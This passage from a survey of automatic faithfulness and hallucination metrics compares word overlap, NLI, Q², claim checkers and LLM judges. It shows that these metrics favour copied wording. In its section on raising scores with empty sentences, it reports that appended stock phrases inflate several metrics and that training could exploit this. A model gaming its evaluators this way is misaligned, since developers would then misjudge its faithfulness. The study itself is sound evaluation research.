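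Annotators first see the conversation and the reply without the source, and decide whether they can interpret everything in the reply. "It was 25" would fail this test as an answer about Harrison's age. Rashkin and colleagues hide the source at first because people who can see it tend to use it to fill gaps in an unclear reply. If the reply is interpretable, annotators then see the source and decide whether it supports all of the information, so one unsupported detail fails the whole reply. Five annotators judge each reply, and a system's AIS score is the percentage of its interpretable replies that pass by majority vote.

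On Wizard of Wikipedia, T5 with control tokens scored 92.4%, plain T5 39.8%, and the human wizards 15.6%. Each score is based on 200 replies to turns containing a question, and it measures whether the replies are supported, not whether they answer the question. The definition also doesn't cover follow-up questions such as "Have you heard that album?", because they make no statement. Rashkin and colleagues leave these to future work, although dialogue systems often produce them.

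People also disagree about whether a source supports a reply. On Wizard of Wikipedia, pairs of annotators agreed 88% of the time. On 50 examples from another conversational dataset, annotators agreed with two of the paper's authors 78% of the time. Many of those disagreements were about names. If a reply mentioned John Mayer and the source contained only "Mayer", the annotators accepted the reply but the authors did not.

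Human judgement is also slow. Practised annotators took 73 seconds per conversational reply, so five judgements on each of 200 replies would take about 20 hours.

### Word overlap and embedding similarity

The simplest automatic score counts shared words. If a reply $u$ and its source $K$ have $n$ words in common, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{n}{|u|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{n}{|K|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2n}{|u| + |K|}.$$

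Precision is the lexical precision from the control-token method. Recall is lower when a reply leaves out parts of the source, which is rarely a fault in conversation. $F_1$ combines precision and recall.

*Q2* (Honovich, Choshen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of how little word overlap reveals about meaning. A system replied, "coffee is very acidic. it has stimulating effects on humans." The 16-word source describes coffee as "slightly acidic" and attributes its stimulating effect to caffeine. Seven of the reply's ten words occur in the source, so precision is 0.70, recall is 0.44 and $F_1$ is 0.54. Changing "very" to "slightly" would correct the reply but raise $F_1$ only to 0.62. Even uncorrected, the reply scores above 0.43, the average for that system's consistent replies.

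BERTScore compares meanings instead of exact words, using a language model's representations of the tokens in context. With $x_i$ the representations of the reply's tokens and $k_j$ those of the source's tokens, precision becomes

$$P = \frac{1}{|u|}\sum_{i} \max_{j} \cos(x_i, k_j).$$

Each reply token's score is its similarity to the closest source token, and $P$ is the average of these scores. Recall is the average similarity of each source token to its closest reply token, and the final score again combines the two. A reply with "handful" can now get credit for matching "few" in the source.

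The method is less suited to detecting small errors. "Very" and "slightly" both modify "acidic" here, so their representations are probably similar, and using the wrong word would barely lower the score. Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025), in *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models*, note more generally that two sentences may have similar representations because they share a subject, even if they state different facts.

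### Entailment models and trained critics

An NLI model takes the source as its first text and the reply as its second, and classifies the pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Honovich and colleagues score entailment as 1, contradiction as 0 and neutral as 0.5. The NLI approach is closer to what human annotators judge, because the model has learned from examples where changing one word can reverse the answer.

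The method is less reliable for conversation, because the source can't entail what speakers say about themselves. In Honovich and colleagues' test, plain entailment recognized only 46.8% of the consistent replies. The usual training data is also a problem. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, a 2026 comparison of low-compute detection methods, notes that in the first attempt to check summaries with NLI, models trained on standard NLI data did poorly.

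A critic trained on dialogue avoids some of these problems. Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues built FaithCritic, which takes a source and a reply and classifies the reply as faithful or hallucinated. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pre-trained language model, on 34,000 replies paired with their sources. About 14,000 were Wizard of Wikipedia replies that annotators had labelled as hallucinated. The other 20,000 were faithful and included replies rewritten by FaithDial's editors.

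The classifier correctly labelled 86.5% of test replies from the dataset it was trained on. On BEGIN, a benchmark of labelled replies from dialogue models, its accuracy was 71.6%, compared with 61.1% for the same model trained on MNLI, a general natural language inference (NLI) dataset.

The paper also gives hallucination rates from both FaithCritic and human judges for several T5 models.

| Test conversations | Training replies | FaithCritic | Human judges |
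|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | Wizard of Wikipedia | 46.5% | 55.8% |
| FaithDial | FaithDial | 4.3% | 23.2% |
| CMU-DoG | CMU-DoG | 95.5% | 68.4% |
| CMU-DoG | FaithDial | 21.8% | 48.4% |
| Topical-Chat | Topical-Chat | 95.0% | 71.4% |
| Topical-Chat | FaithDial | 59.3% | 41.0% |

FaithCritic scored the better model higher each time but exaggerated the difference, most of all on CMU-DoG, where it showed a gap of 74 points and human judges found a gap of 20. Some of the faithful examples used to train it came from FaithDial's editors, so it may have learned to recognize their style as well as support from the source. This is a reason to doubt the FaithCritic result, mentioned earlier, that a model fine-tuned on FaithDial produced no unsupported replies when it received no conversation.

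### Checking a reply with questions

Honovich and colleagues propose Q², a method that turns a reply into questions and looks for their answers in the source. It works as follows on the coffee reply.

1. A program marks the names and noun phrases in the reply. One of them is "coffee".
2. A T5 model writes a question that has this phrase as its answer, "What is very acidic?" A question-answering model then answers it from the reply. If the result were anything other than "coffee", Q² would discard the question.
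3. The question-answering model tries to answer the same question from the source. It finds no answer, because the source describes coffee only as slightly acidic.
4. Q² compares the two answers. Identical answers score 1, and a missing answer scores 0, as here. If the answers differ, an NLI model compares them, with the question placed before each. This allows "LA" to match "Los Angeles". Entailment scores 1 and contradiction 0, and a neutral verdict gets the word-overlap $F_1$ of the two answers.
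5. The score for the reply is the average over all its questions.

Q² detected this error only because the wrong word ended up in the question. "Very acidic" is not a noun phrase, so Q² would not generate a question with it as the answer. If the T5 model had generated "What is acidic?", the answer from the source would have been "coffee" and the score would have been 1.

The paper doesn't list the other questions about this reply. Suppose there were two more, with the answers "stimulating effects" and "humans", and the source supported both. The average would be (0 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.67. At a threshold of 0.5, the reply would count as consistent because averaging lets supported parts offset unsupported ones, but it would fail under AIS.

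Q² also discards questions that have "I" or "you" as their subject or contain "my" or "your". Honovich and colleagues added this filter so that opinions would not affect a score for factual content. As a result, a bot can claim to have grown coffee for 15 years without lowering its score, provided its other statements match the source. The filter also misses some opinions. One system replied that purple was its favourite colour and lies between red and blue, and the source supported the second part. Q² generated the question "What is purple?" with the answer "my favorite color", found a different answer in the source, and lowered the reply's score.

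If no question remains after filtering, Q² checks entailment for the whole reply instead. This happened for 6% to 8% of the labelled replies and about 20% of randomly chosen ones, which contain more small talk.

To test the method, three of the authors labelled replies from two systems trained on Wizard of Wikipedia, collecting 150 consistent and 150 inconsistent replies from each. The table gives the mean scores.

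| Score | First system, inconsistent | First system, consistent | Second system, inconsistent | Second system, consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q² | 0.238 | 0.696 | 0.135 | 0.756 |
| Plain entailment | 0.500 | 0.723 | 0.370 | 0.717 |
| Word overlap $F_1$ | 0.299 | 0.426 | 0.270 | 0.526 |
| BERTScore | 0.179 | 0.291 | 0.145 | 0.376 |

With a threshold of 0.5, Q² classified 77.3% of the replies correctly, compared with 65.3% for plain entailment. A version of Q² that compared answers only by word overlap reached 73.1%. Q² flagged 87% of the inconsistent replies but also flagged 32% of the consistent ones. Accuracy on ordinary output could be quite different, because the labellers left out consistent replies that were only small talk and looked for challenging inconsistent ones.

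Comparing whole systems is easier than judging single replies. Honovich and colleagues simulated systems in which 5% to 25% of replies were inconsistent. Q²'s rankings of these systems had an average correlation of 0.98 with the true order. Plain entailment reached 0.92 and even word overlap reached 0.88, presumably because many scoring errors on single replies cancel out over hundreds of replies.

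### How much the source changes a reply's probability

Nandwani, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Pointwise Mutual Information Based Metric and Decoding Strategy for Faithful Generation*, compare how probable a language model finds the reply with the source and without it. With $H$ the conversation, the score is the conditional pointwise mutual information

$$\mathrm{PMI}(u; K \mid H) = \log \frac{P(u \mid K, H)}{P(u \mid H)}.$$

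If the reply has a probability of 0.001 with the source and 0.00005 without it, the ratio is 20 and the score is about 3.0. If the reply is unrelated to the source, the two probabilities are similar and the score is close to 0. The probabilities come from an ordinary pre-trained model that was not trained on labelled replies. A model with 560 million parameters did about as well as larger ones.

Most other scores ignore the conversation, so they have trouble with replies like "he was 25 years old", which don't identify who "he" is. This formula includes the conversation as $H$, and performance on BEGIN fell when Nandwani and colleagues removed it.

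The formula measures how much the source influences a reply, which is not quite the same as whether the source supports it. A source about the acidity of coffee probably also makes the incorrect reply "coffee is very acidic" more likely, though less so than the correct version. The score is also a sum over the reply's words, so words that the source makes much more likely can offset an invented detail, much as supported answers can in Q². No particular value separates faithful from unfaithful replies, so a user needs some labelled replies to choose a threshold.

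### Claim checkers

A claim checker scores one sentence at a time. Given a document and a sentence, *MiniCheck* (2024) returns a score between 0 and 1 and labels the sentence as supported if the score is above 0.5. If there are several documents, the sentence needs support from only one.

Factual consistency can be scored with an entailment model trained on data designed for this task. To create the data, GPT-3.5 splits a human-written statement into single facts. GPT-4 writes two sentences for each fact that support it only in combination, and then writes a document that paraphrases all of these sentences. GPT-4 also writes versions of the document with one sentence missing, so that one of the facts loses its support. The same statement therefore appears with documents that support it and with very similar ones that don't, so a model can't learn to predict support from the statement alone.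 A second procedure starts from real documents and removes their sentences one by one.

*MiniCheck* trains a Flan-T5 model with 770 million parameters on the resulting 14,000 examples and 21,000 from an existing NLI dataset. It reports balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of ten datasets with human labels. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported sentences accepted and the share of unsupported sentences rejected, so guessing would score 50%. MiniCheck scored 74.7% and GPT-4 scored 75.3%. The same Flan-T5 model scored 61.4% when trained only on the NLI dataset. Checking the 13,000 test sentences cost 24 cents with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4.

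Splitting each sentence into single facts before checking it made little difference to GPT-4 (up 0.3 points) and slightly hurt MiniCheck (down 1.4), although it multiplied the computation required. Rewriting sentences to make sense without their context didn't help either, but this may not hold for dialogue, where "it" and "he" often refer to something another speaker mentioned. When Seo, Han and colleagues (*Verifying the Verifiers*, 2025) assembled statements from 14 fact-checking datasets, they discarded about 42% because a language model judged them ambiguous or impossible to verify as they stood.

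Checkers can also be too strict. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) traces 41% of a checker's errors on scientific claims to overcautiousness, meaning it rejected a claim unless the text explicitly stated every part. Such a checker would reject the claim about George Harrison's age because the source does not state it explicitly.

### Language models as judges

The most flexible method is to give a general-purpose language model the source, the reply and instructions for judging the reply. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) used a short prompt to check summaries. The prompt defines hallucination as information that the article doesn't support, then asks for a reason and the exact words of the first unsupported passage, or "none". A program counts any answer except "none" as a hallucination. Like AIS, this method fails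 a text for a single unsupported detail.

Other judges return a proportion. In *HalluScan* (2026), the judge splits a reply into a set of claims $S$ and checks each one, and the score is

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{|\{c \in S : c \text{ is supported}\}|}{|S|}.$$

The coffee reply, with one claim about acidity and one about stimulating effects, would score 0.5. The HalluScan judge checks claims against the supplied text and general knowledge, so a true statement that the source doesn't contain could pass. "Faithfulness" scores from two judges can therefore measure different things.

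Worked examples in the prompt help a judge apply the intended standard. Seo and colleagues tested 12 language models with and without nine such examples, and performance improved for all but one. OpenAI's o1 with examples did best. FaithJudge, described earlier, also uses worked examples.

### Agreement with people

On BEGIN, Nandwani and colleagues found that a randomly chosen faithful reply had a higher mutual-information score than a randomly chosen reply of another kind about 91% of the time. The figure was 80% for each of Q², plain word overlap and BERTScore. So by this measure, Q² did not have the clear lead on these replies that it had in its own paper. Q² did better than word overlap and BERTScore when the scores were used to classify replies as faithful or not.

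In a 2025 paper subtitled *The Mirage of Hallucination Detection*, Kulkarni and colleagues made a broader comparison. The table shows agreement with human labels on three parts of BEGIN and on two sets of ChatGPT answers from another benchmark, HaluEval. The researchers used a weighted $F_1$ for the two classes to measure GPT-4 and FaithCritic, which give a yes or no, and the area under the precision–recall curve for Q² and BERTScore, which give a number. Guessing would score about 0.5 on both scales, but the two pairs of columns are not strictly comparable.

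| Replies | GPT-4 | FaithCritic | Q² | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEGIN, CMU-DoG | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| BEGIN, Topical-Chat | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| BEGIN, Wizard of Wikipedia | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| HaluEval, dialogue | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| HaluEval, questions | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Average | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

GPT-4 was the only one that stayed well above chance everywhere. Malin and colleagues reviewed studies of summarization, question answering and translation, and likewise found that language-model judges' scores usually correlate best with human judgments.

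Some of the other figures are less impressive than they look, because few of the CMU-DoG and Topical-Chat replies are faithful and a method can get a good result there by rejecting almost everything. At its best threshold, BERTScore classified every reply in those two sets as hallucinated, and FaithCritic classified nearly every reply that way. Nandwani and colleagues found that FaithCritic's $F_1$ for identifying faithful replies was 0.79 on Wizard of Wikipedia, 0.16 on CMU-DoG and 0.04 on Topical-Chat.

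### Agreement between scores

Kulkarni and colleagues also found that most of the scores correlate weakly with one another. Even checkers with similar overall accuracy can flag different claims. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, compared five checkers on LLM-AggreFact, including GPT-4 Turbo (76.2% balanced accuracy) and a larger, 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck (77.4%). On 5 of 14 datasets, those two agreed on fewer than half of the claims that at least one of them had flagged as unsupported. A developer studying a system's mistakes will therefore see a different set depending on which of the two checkers they use.

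The checkers also differ in the hallucination rates they estimate. On summaries of broadcast interviews, all five had a balanced accuracy of 68% to 72%, but GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the share of unsupported claims, by up to 13 percentage points for one system, while two of the smaller checkers overestimated it. A whole summary counts as unsupported if any of its claims is unsupported, and GPT-4 Turbo's largest error in estimating the share of such summaries was 30 points.

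Godbole and Jia then used the checkers to compare pairs of systems. GPT-4 Turbo was wrong about 26% of pairs and the larger MiniCheck about 20%. In these cases, the checker found a significant difference where the human labels showed none, or missed one that they did show. No checker put the worse system first when the labels showed a significant difference. (They also found that the checkers rely heavily on wording shared with the source, which the next section examines.)

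More recent judges agree better, at least on news summaries. Atasoy and colleagues found that GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two small models from 2025, matched the human labels on 86% to 89% of summaries and each other on 91% to 94%. On one of the two datasets, SummEval, only 18.4% of the summaries are labeled as containing hallucinations, so a judge that never reported any would be right 81.6% of the time.

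### Errors in the human labels

Some of the remaining disagreement is due to the labels. Seo and colleagues examined 1,749 labelled claims and found 6.7% mislabelled and another 9.1% ambiguous. One ambiguous claim mentioned the "Red Devils" where the document had "United", so a reader had to know that both are names for Manchester United. After they corrected the labels and removed the ambiguous claims, the larger MiniCheck dropped from second to fifth among nine checkers, behind language models it had seemed to beat. The correction may favour language models somewhat, because people re-examined only claims on which at least one such model had disagreed with the label. Seo and colleagues excluded the four models they used to select these claims from the ranking.

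Atasoy and colleagues had two people re-examine summaries on which the models and the labels disagreed. When both models contradicted the original label, the reviewers agreed with the models in 71% of cases on one dataset and 87% on the other. But the reviewers could read the models' explanations while deciding, and fluent explanations may have persuaded them in some borderline cases.

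## How copying and paraphrasing distort consistency scores

Most consistency scores respond to a reply's wording as well as its meaning, so they can remain inaccurate even after the human labels are corrected. In an example adapted from Daheim and colleagues, the source is "The Flash first appeared in Showcase #4 October 1956", and a user asks which comic series the Flash comes from. One system replies, "He first appeared in Showcase #4 November 1956." The month is wrong, but six of the reply's eight words occur in the source, so its word precision is 6/8 = 0.75. Another system replies, "His first appearance was in Showcase #4 in October 1956." This reply is entirely correct, but its precision is only 6/10 = 0.60. The source lacks "his", "appearance" and "was", and it has only one "in", so the repeated "in" counts once.

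No threshold can sort these two replies correctly, since any threshold low enough to accept the true paraphrase also accepts the false near-copy. The near-copy has two words that the source lacks, "he" and "November". Each lowers precision by one eighth, although only "November" is an error. Counting pairs of neighbouring words widens the gap. The source contains four of the near-copy's seven pairs (0.57) and three of the paraphrase's nine (0.33).

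A score based on similarity of meaning should give the paraphrase some credit for "appearance", because the source has "appeared". But it probably also gives the near-copy credit for the wrong month, because "November" and "October" occur in similar sentences.

### Why word overlap seems to work

Scores like these can still agree fairly well with human labels, because copied replies are supported more often than others. Suppose that 50 of 100 replies copy heavily and the source supports 45 of them. The other 50 are worded differently from the source, which supports 15 of them. A program that accepts every copied reply and rejects the rest judges 80 of the 100 correctly without checking any facts. Its 20 errors are the five unsupported copies it accepts and the 15 supported paraphrases it rejects.

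These invented numbers illustrate what researchers mean by a spurious correlation between word overlap and support. Overlap predicts support in ordinary data, but fails when supported text shares few words with the source or unsupported text shares many. Those cases matter most to a developer trying to make a system copy less. *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026), a study of systems that check biomedical claims, reports word overlap but warns against ranking systems by it, since overlap cannot distinguish a faithful paraphrase from an invented sentence with similar terminology. The study still uses the measure to spot empty or wholly copied text.

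### The BEGIN benchmark

Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues built BEGIN to find out whether the scores used for dialogue depended on this correlation. They trained GPT-2, T5, DoHA and T5 with control tokens on each of the three dialogue datasets and collected 12,288 replies. Three annotators labelled each reply after seeing its source and the previous turn. By majority label, 70.1% of the replies were unsupported, 23.5% were fully supported and 6.4% were generic.

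The researchers then divided the replies into three groups by density, the measure that gives long copied runs extra weight. They applied three scores based on word overlap, three based on similarity of meaning (including BERTScore), and the question-based Q². On all seven, unsupported replies with high density scored higher on average than supported replies with low density, so the Flash example is typical.

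Among low-density replies, Q² was the only metric that still scored supported replies clearly higher than unsupported ones. That makes sense, because Q² compares short answers rather than whole sentences. But averaging over several questions could give a near-copy too much credit, as with the coffee reply.

Generic replies had a lower median than unsupported ones on the overlap and similarity scores, and Q² did not separate the two. A reply such as "Sorry, I'm not sure about this topic" shares almost no words with any source. A developer using these scores to choose between systems would therefore tend to prefer one that gives unsupported replies over one that gives generic replies like this.

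Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues also tested classifiers that sort replies into the three types. The best reached an $F_1$ of 45.9%, averaged over the types with equal weight. Calling every reply unsupported would score about 27%. When replies copied the source, the classifiers were better at recognizing supported ones and usually worse at recognizing unsupported ones.

The test was unfair to classifiers trained on ordinary NLI data because the researchers treated the label "neutral" as meaning "generic". A reply that adds a fact the source never mentions is also neutral in the NLI sense, so a model that labeled it correctly would be marked wrong. This probably explains part of the weak results for those models, which scored between 26% and 36%, but not the 45.9% scored by a T5 model trained on 8,000 examples made for the three types.

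### Longer sources

All the scores were lower for replies based on CMU-DoG and Topical-Chat than for those based on Wizard of Wikipedia. In the first two datasets, whose sources are much longer, supported replies scored almost the same as unsupported ones.

For word-overlap $F_1$, arithmetic accounts for much of the drop. In the formula $2n/(|u|+|K|)$, the number of shared words $n$ cannot exceed the reply's length $|u|$. The best possible score for a ten-word reply is therefore $20/37 = 0.54$ with an average-length source from Wizard of Wikipedia and $20/281 = 0.07$ with one from Topical-Chat. Q² scores also fell, though this arithmetic does not apply to them. The three datasets also differ in topic and style, so BEGIN cannot show how much of the drop is due to length alone.

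Godbole and Jia isolated one effect of length. Many checkers can read only a few hundred words at once, so they split a long document and ask whether any one piece supports the claim. Godbole and Jia ran the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck on whole documents and again on pieces of 500 tokens. For a claim $c$ and a document $d$ with pieces $d^{(1)}, \dots, d^{(m)}$, they measured how much overlap the splitting destroyed:

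$$\Delta = r(d, c) - \max_k\, r(d^{(k)}, c),$$

where $r$ is the share of the claim's word pairs that occur in the text. When $\Delta$ was above zero, meaning that no single piece contained all the matching pairs, splitting changed the verdict from supported to unsupported in more than 10% of cases on 8 of 11 datasets. The opposite change stayed below 5%. A reply that combines facts from distant parts of its source is thus at a disadvantage, even if every fact is right.

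### The same bias in claim checkers and GPT-4

Newer methods share the weakness of the scores in BEGIN, which date from 2022 or earlier. Godbole and Jia sorted the LLM-AggreFact claims for each type of task into five groups by the share of word pairs copied from the document, then tested their five checkers, including GPT-4 Turbo, on each group.

For summaries and long answers, the checkers caught only about half of the unsupported claims in the group with the most copying, such as copied sentences with a small error. All five checkers also wrongly rejected supported claims more often when those claims used few of the document's word pairs.

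Both errors favour systems that copy, so they can make equally reliable systems look very different. Suppose that 10% of claims are unsupported in both a copying system and a paraphrasing system. For the copying system, a checker catches half of the unsupported claims and wrongly rejects 5% of the supported ones, so it reports an error rate of 5% + 4.5% = 9.5%. For the paraphrasing system, it catches 90% of the unsupported claims but wrongly rejects 30% of the supported ones, so it reports 9% + 27% = 36%. Only the figure of one half comes from Godbole and Jia's data; the others are hypothetical.

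The LLM-AggreFact benchmark may encourage checkers to rely on matching claims to passages. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* analyses GPT-4o-mini's written reasoning on about 24,000 of the benchmark's claims. In most cases the model only had to find a passage that matched the claim. A checker can therefore do well on the benchmark without being able to combine facts or calculate. For example, the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck rejected the claim that water boils at 100°C when the document gave the temperature as 212°F. The analysis probably overstates how simple the benchmark is, because it left out the fifth of claims on which GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the human label.

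A pattern in existing claims cannot prove that wording causes the errors, because claims that share few words with a document may also require more inference, which would make them harder for any checker. A better test changes the wording while keeping the facts the same.

### Changing the wording but not the facts

Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, ran that test on summaries. They first sorted the summaries by difficulty, using a small neural network trained to predict human labels from surface features such as shared word pairs, shared names and the summary's length relative to its source. They counted a summary as easy if the network predicted its label correctly with high confidence, and as hard if it predicted the wrong label with high confidence.

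All six scores tested were worse at separating supported from unsupported summaries in the hard group. QuestEval, which uses questions and answers, and SummaC, which uses an NLI model, declined most. MiniCheck and a GPT-4o-mini judge declined less. Some of the decline may come from labeling errors, because an obviously faithful summary that annotators had marked as unfaithful would also end up in the hard group.

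In their main experiment, Ramprasad and Wallace used summaries containing an error and versions that people had corrected with as few changes as possible. A GPT-4 model also paraphrased the faulty summaries, simplified them or replaced words with synonyms, which was meant to keep the facts unchanged. A good score should rise after the correction and barely change after the rewriting.

QuestEval scores did not rise meaningfully after corrections. SummaC, AlignScore and UniEval scores changed a lot after harmless rewriting, and some scores changed more after rewriting than after a factual correction. MiniCheck and UniEval often gave lower scores to sentences rephrased with a negative. In one such rephrasing, a summary saying that its author "mistakenly believed" a test was on a certain day was changed to say that the author "did not realize" it was on a different day. Only the GPT-4o-mini judge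 both reliably gave higher scores after corrections and changed its scores little after rewriting.

One rewrite, which was closer to copying, left the error in place and added an irrelevant sentence from the source. Most scores rose, often by at least as much as when the error was corrected. If a score is the share of supported sentences, some rise is correct, because the summary contains one more supported sentence. But a developer who uses the score to check whether the error is gone will draw the wrong conclusion. A dialogue system could raise its scores in the same way by attaching a copied sentence to each reply.

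Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, repeated the rewriting on summaries of science fiction stories, human rights judgments and computer science papers. All six scores they tested changed to some extent. AlignScore fell sharply for paraphrased and shortened summaries of the judgments, and UniEval was sensitive to most kinds of rewriting. The large MiniCheck model's scores barely changed, except when GPT-4o had added a negative that kept the logical meaning the same.

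That last result complicates Godbole and Jia's finding, because the large MiniCheck was one of the checkers that rejected heavy paraphrases. An ordinary GPT-4o paraphrase may be milder than the most reworded claims in their data, or those claims may have required more inference. The evidence that wording alone changes scores is clear for the older metrics but more mixed for the large MiniCheck.

AlignScore drops when summaries are paraphrased, which is further reason to suspect that part of the benefit Long and colleagues measured for their copying prompts came from the way consistency was scored.

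### Raising a score with empty sentences

Ramprasad and Wallace then asked whether someone could raise the scores deliberately. They collected the word pairs most typical of high-scoring summaries and used them to build the sentence fragment "the document discusses". They also wrote a full sentence claiming that the summary follows from the document, and added each to existing summaries.

SummaC, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck gave the phrases high scores even with no summary attached. Appending the phrases to a summary raised its score by about 0.10 to 0.15 on average, roughly as much as correcting a real error. The gain was often larger than the gain from switching from summaries by small models such as Llama 7B to summaries by large models such as GPT-4.

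Individual changes could be much larger, as in these examples that Ramprasad and Wallace picked out.

| Score | Summary | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC | 147 people, including 142 students, are in critical condition. | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| UniEval | Byte Pair Encoding offers benefits in terms of confidentiality | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| MiniCheck | Water exhibits a phenomenon known as "structural memory". | 0.005 | 0.49 |

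At the usual threshold of 0.5, the first two summaries change from unsupported to supported, while the third stays just below it. Training that rewards a high score could favour such phrases, just as it favoured copied sentences in the reinforcement-learning experiment described earlier.

### Judges that fall back on memory

The added phrases hardly changed the GPT-4o-mini judge's assessments of summaries, but it sometimes based them on world knowledge from its training instead of the source.

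To measure this, Ramprasad and Wallace paired Wikipedia claims with altered versions of both the claim and the article. A claim that was true in the world could be unsupported by the altered article, and a judge of faithfulness should then give it a lower score. The judge scored the unsupported claim above the supported one in 0.2% of cases when the source was true, but in about 3% when the source was altered and the unsupported claim was true in the world. The average gap between the scores of supported and unsupported claims also narrowed with altered sources.

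Even with false sources, the judge ranked about 97% of the pairs correctly. For most purposes, its errors are a smaller problem than those affecting the older scores, but they matter more when sources are fictional, out of date or newer than the judge's training data.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, found a far larger effect in a related task. They gave 13 judges a question, a reference answer and a sentence to grade against that reference. Then they replaced the reference with a wrong answer and told the judges to still grade by it. When the replacement was an arbitrary answer of the same general type, GPT-4o's accuracy on science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. A judge that rejected every sentence would have scored 50%, and the judges mostly erred by rejecting sentences that matched the new reference.

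GPT-4o lost 22 points when the wrong answer was more plausible. GPT-5 lost at most 3 in any reported comparison, and one Qwen model did much better when it reasoned before answering. Stronger reasoning models therefore seem to have largely overcome this problem, at least for short reference answers. A judge has more to overlook in a source of several pages, and Lee and colleagues did not test sources of that length.

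### Judges in 2026

Several studies from 2026 show that paraphrase is still a problem for methods that rely on a small NLI model. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested one such model on the answers in RAGTruth. The model gave claims containing a marked hallucination a median entailment score of 0.986, almost the same as the 0.995 it gave claims without errors. Combining many of its outputs into a graph of claims and evidence made the model about as good as a language-model judge at finding errors in those answers.

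The same graph failed on summaries from another collection, HaluEval, where it flagged 96% of the hallucinated summaries but also 92% of the correct ones. Kumar and colleagues explain that it flagged correct summaries because the NLI model treats paraphrases as unsupported.

Language-model judges do better, but their overall accuracy has not risen much since 2024. On 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, Kumar and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy of 77.5% to 79.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, slightly above GPT-4's 2024 result. The comparison is rough because the samples differ, and wrong labels limit how high any judge can score.

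*SIRIN* (2026) reports how often detectors give a hallucinated response a higher hallucination score than a faithful one on RAGTruth's question-answering and summarization tasks. GPT-5.4 mini, used as a judge without further training, did so 88.8% of the time for answers and 82.0% for summaries. Two small classifiers did so about 81% of the time for answers and 63% for summaries. Summaries may be harder because they reword and condense more, or because their sources are longer. A small Qwen model trained for the task scored above 91% on both, so the gap is not inevitable.

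A judge model can pass a paraphrase test and still be poor at finding errors. *SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026) compared 11 judge models using two sets of automatic tests. The first was a fixed set of generic changes, including paraphrasing, reformatting and altering the length. Judges of quite different quality all passed most of these tests, and their pass rates had almost no relation to how well they agreed with human labels on FaithBench, a collection of model-written summaries (a rank correlation of 0.10). The second set was designed specifically to test faithfulness, and it ranked the judges much as the human labels did (0.85). The near-zero correlation is uncertain because the fixed set contributed only 55 test cases, but the results suggest that current judges tolerate changes of style fairly well and differ mainly in whether they notice a changed fact.

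*When Verification Fails* (2026) describes a shortcut that may let a model miss one wrong detail in a near-copy of the source. Given a scientific claim with several conditions, models tended to check only the most prominent one and accept the whole claim if the evidence supported that condition. Models with near-perfect results on existing benchmarks did this too. The shortcut works on those benchmarks because their false claims usually have the error in the most prominent place.

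Judge models also differ in how many errors they detect. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a small study of questions that a source only partly answers, Claude Sonnet 5.5 found many more added claims than Claude Haiku 4.5 in the same answers. The choice of judge changed which of two systems looked better.

Some evaluations also give the judge a reference answer written by a person, which gives the response a second text to match. Kumar and colleagues tested this on news summaries. A judge that saw only the article wrongly flagged 31% of the correct sentences. When it also saw a human-written summary, it wrongly flagged 70%, apparently because it treated anything missing from that summary as unsupported. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) reports that judges favour their own summaries more strongly when the summaries being compared share fewer words with a human-written one.

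These overall results don't separate copied claims from paraphrased ones, so we can't tell whether the newest judges still have the bias that Godbole and Jia found in GPT-4 Turbo. Until someone repeats that comparison, a developer has to consider four kinds of reply separately. The table gives an example of each kind about the Flash, along with its word precision.

| Reply | Example | Precision | Error it invites |
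|---|---|---|---|
| Copied, supported | He first appeared in Showcase #4 October 1956. | 0.88 | The score is right about support, but a reader may assume that the reply also answers the user. |
| Copied, unsupported | He first appeared in Showcase #4 November 1956. | 0.75 | The score accepts a false detail because the words around it match. |
| Paraphrased, supported | His first appearance was in Showcase #4 in October 1956. | 0.60 | The score rejects a faithful reply because its wording is new. |
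| Paraphrased, unsupported | His debut came in a 1956 comic that began a new era for superheroes. | 0.14 | Most scores reject it, but a language-model judge may accept the addition if it remembers it as true. |

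## Scores that take copying and evasion into account

A system that recites its source would get full marks even on a consistency score with no bias towards copied wording. When a new training method raises a system's faithfulness score, the increase doesn't show whether the system rewords more accurately or just copies more, or whether its replies help anybody. Researchers have tried to correct for copying by comparing systems that copy equally and by adding credit for rewording. To catch evasion, they test separately whether a reply answers the request.

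### Comparing systems that copy equally

Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, measured how faithful a summarization system would become if it only copied more. One of their datasets was Gigaword, where a model writes a headline from the first sentence of a news article. They sorted its 3.8 million training examples into four groups by the coverage of the human-written headline, then fine-tuned a separate BART model on each group, without any technique for improving faithfulness. Three crowdworkers judged each model's headlines for 200 articles. As the models' coverage rose from 50% to 61%, 74% and 87%, faithfulness rose from 71.8% to 79.5%, 86.7% and 89.2%.

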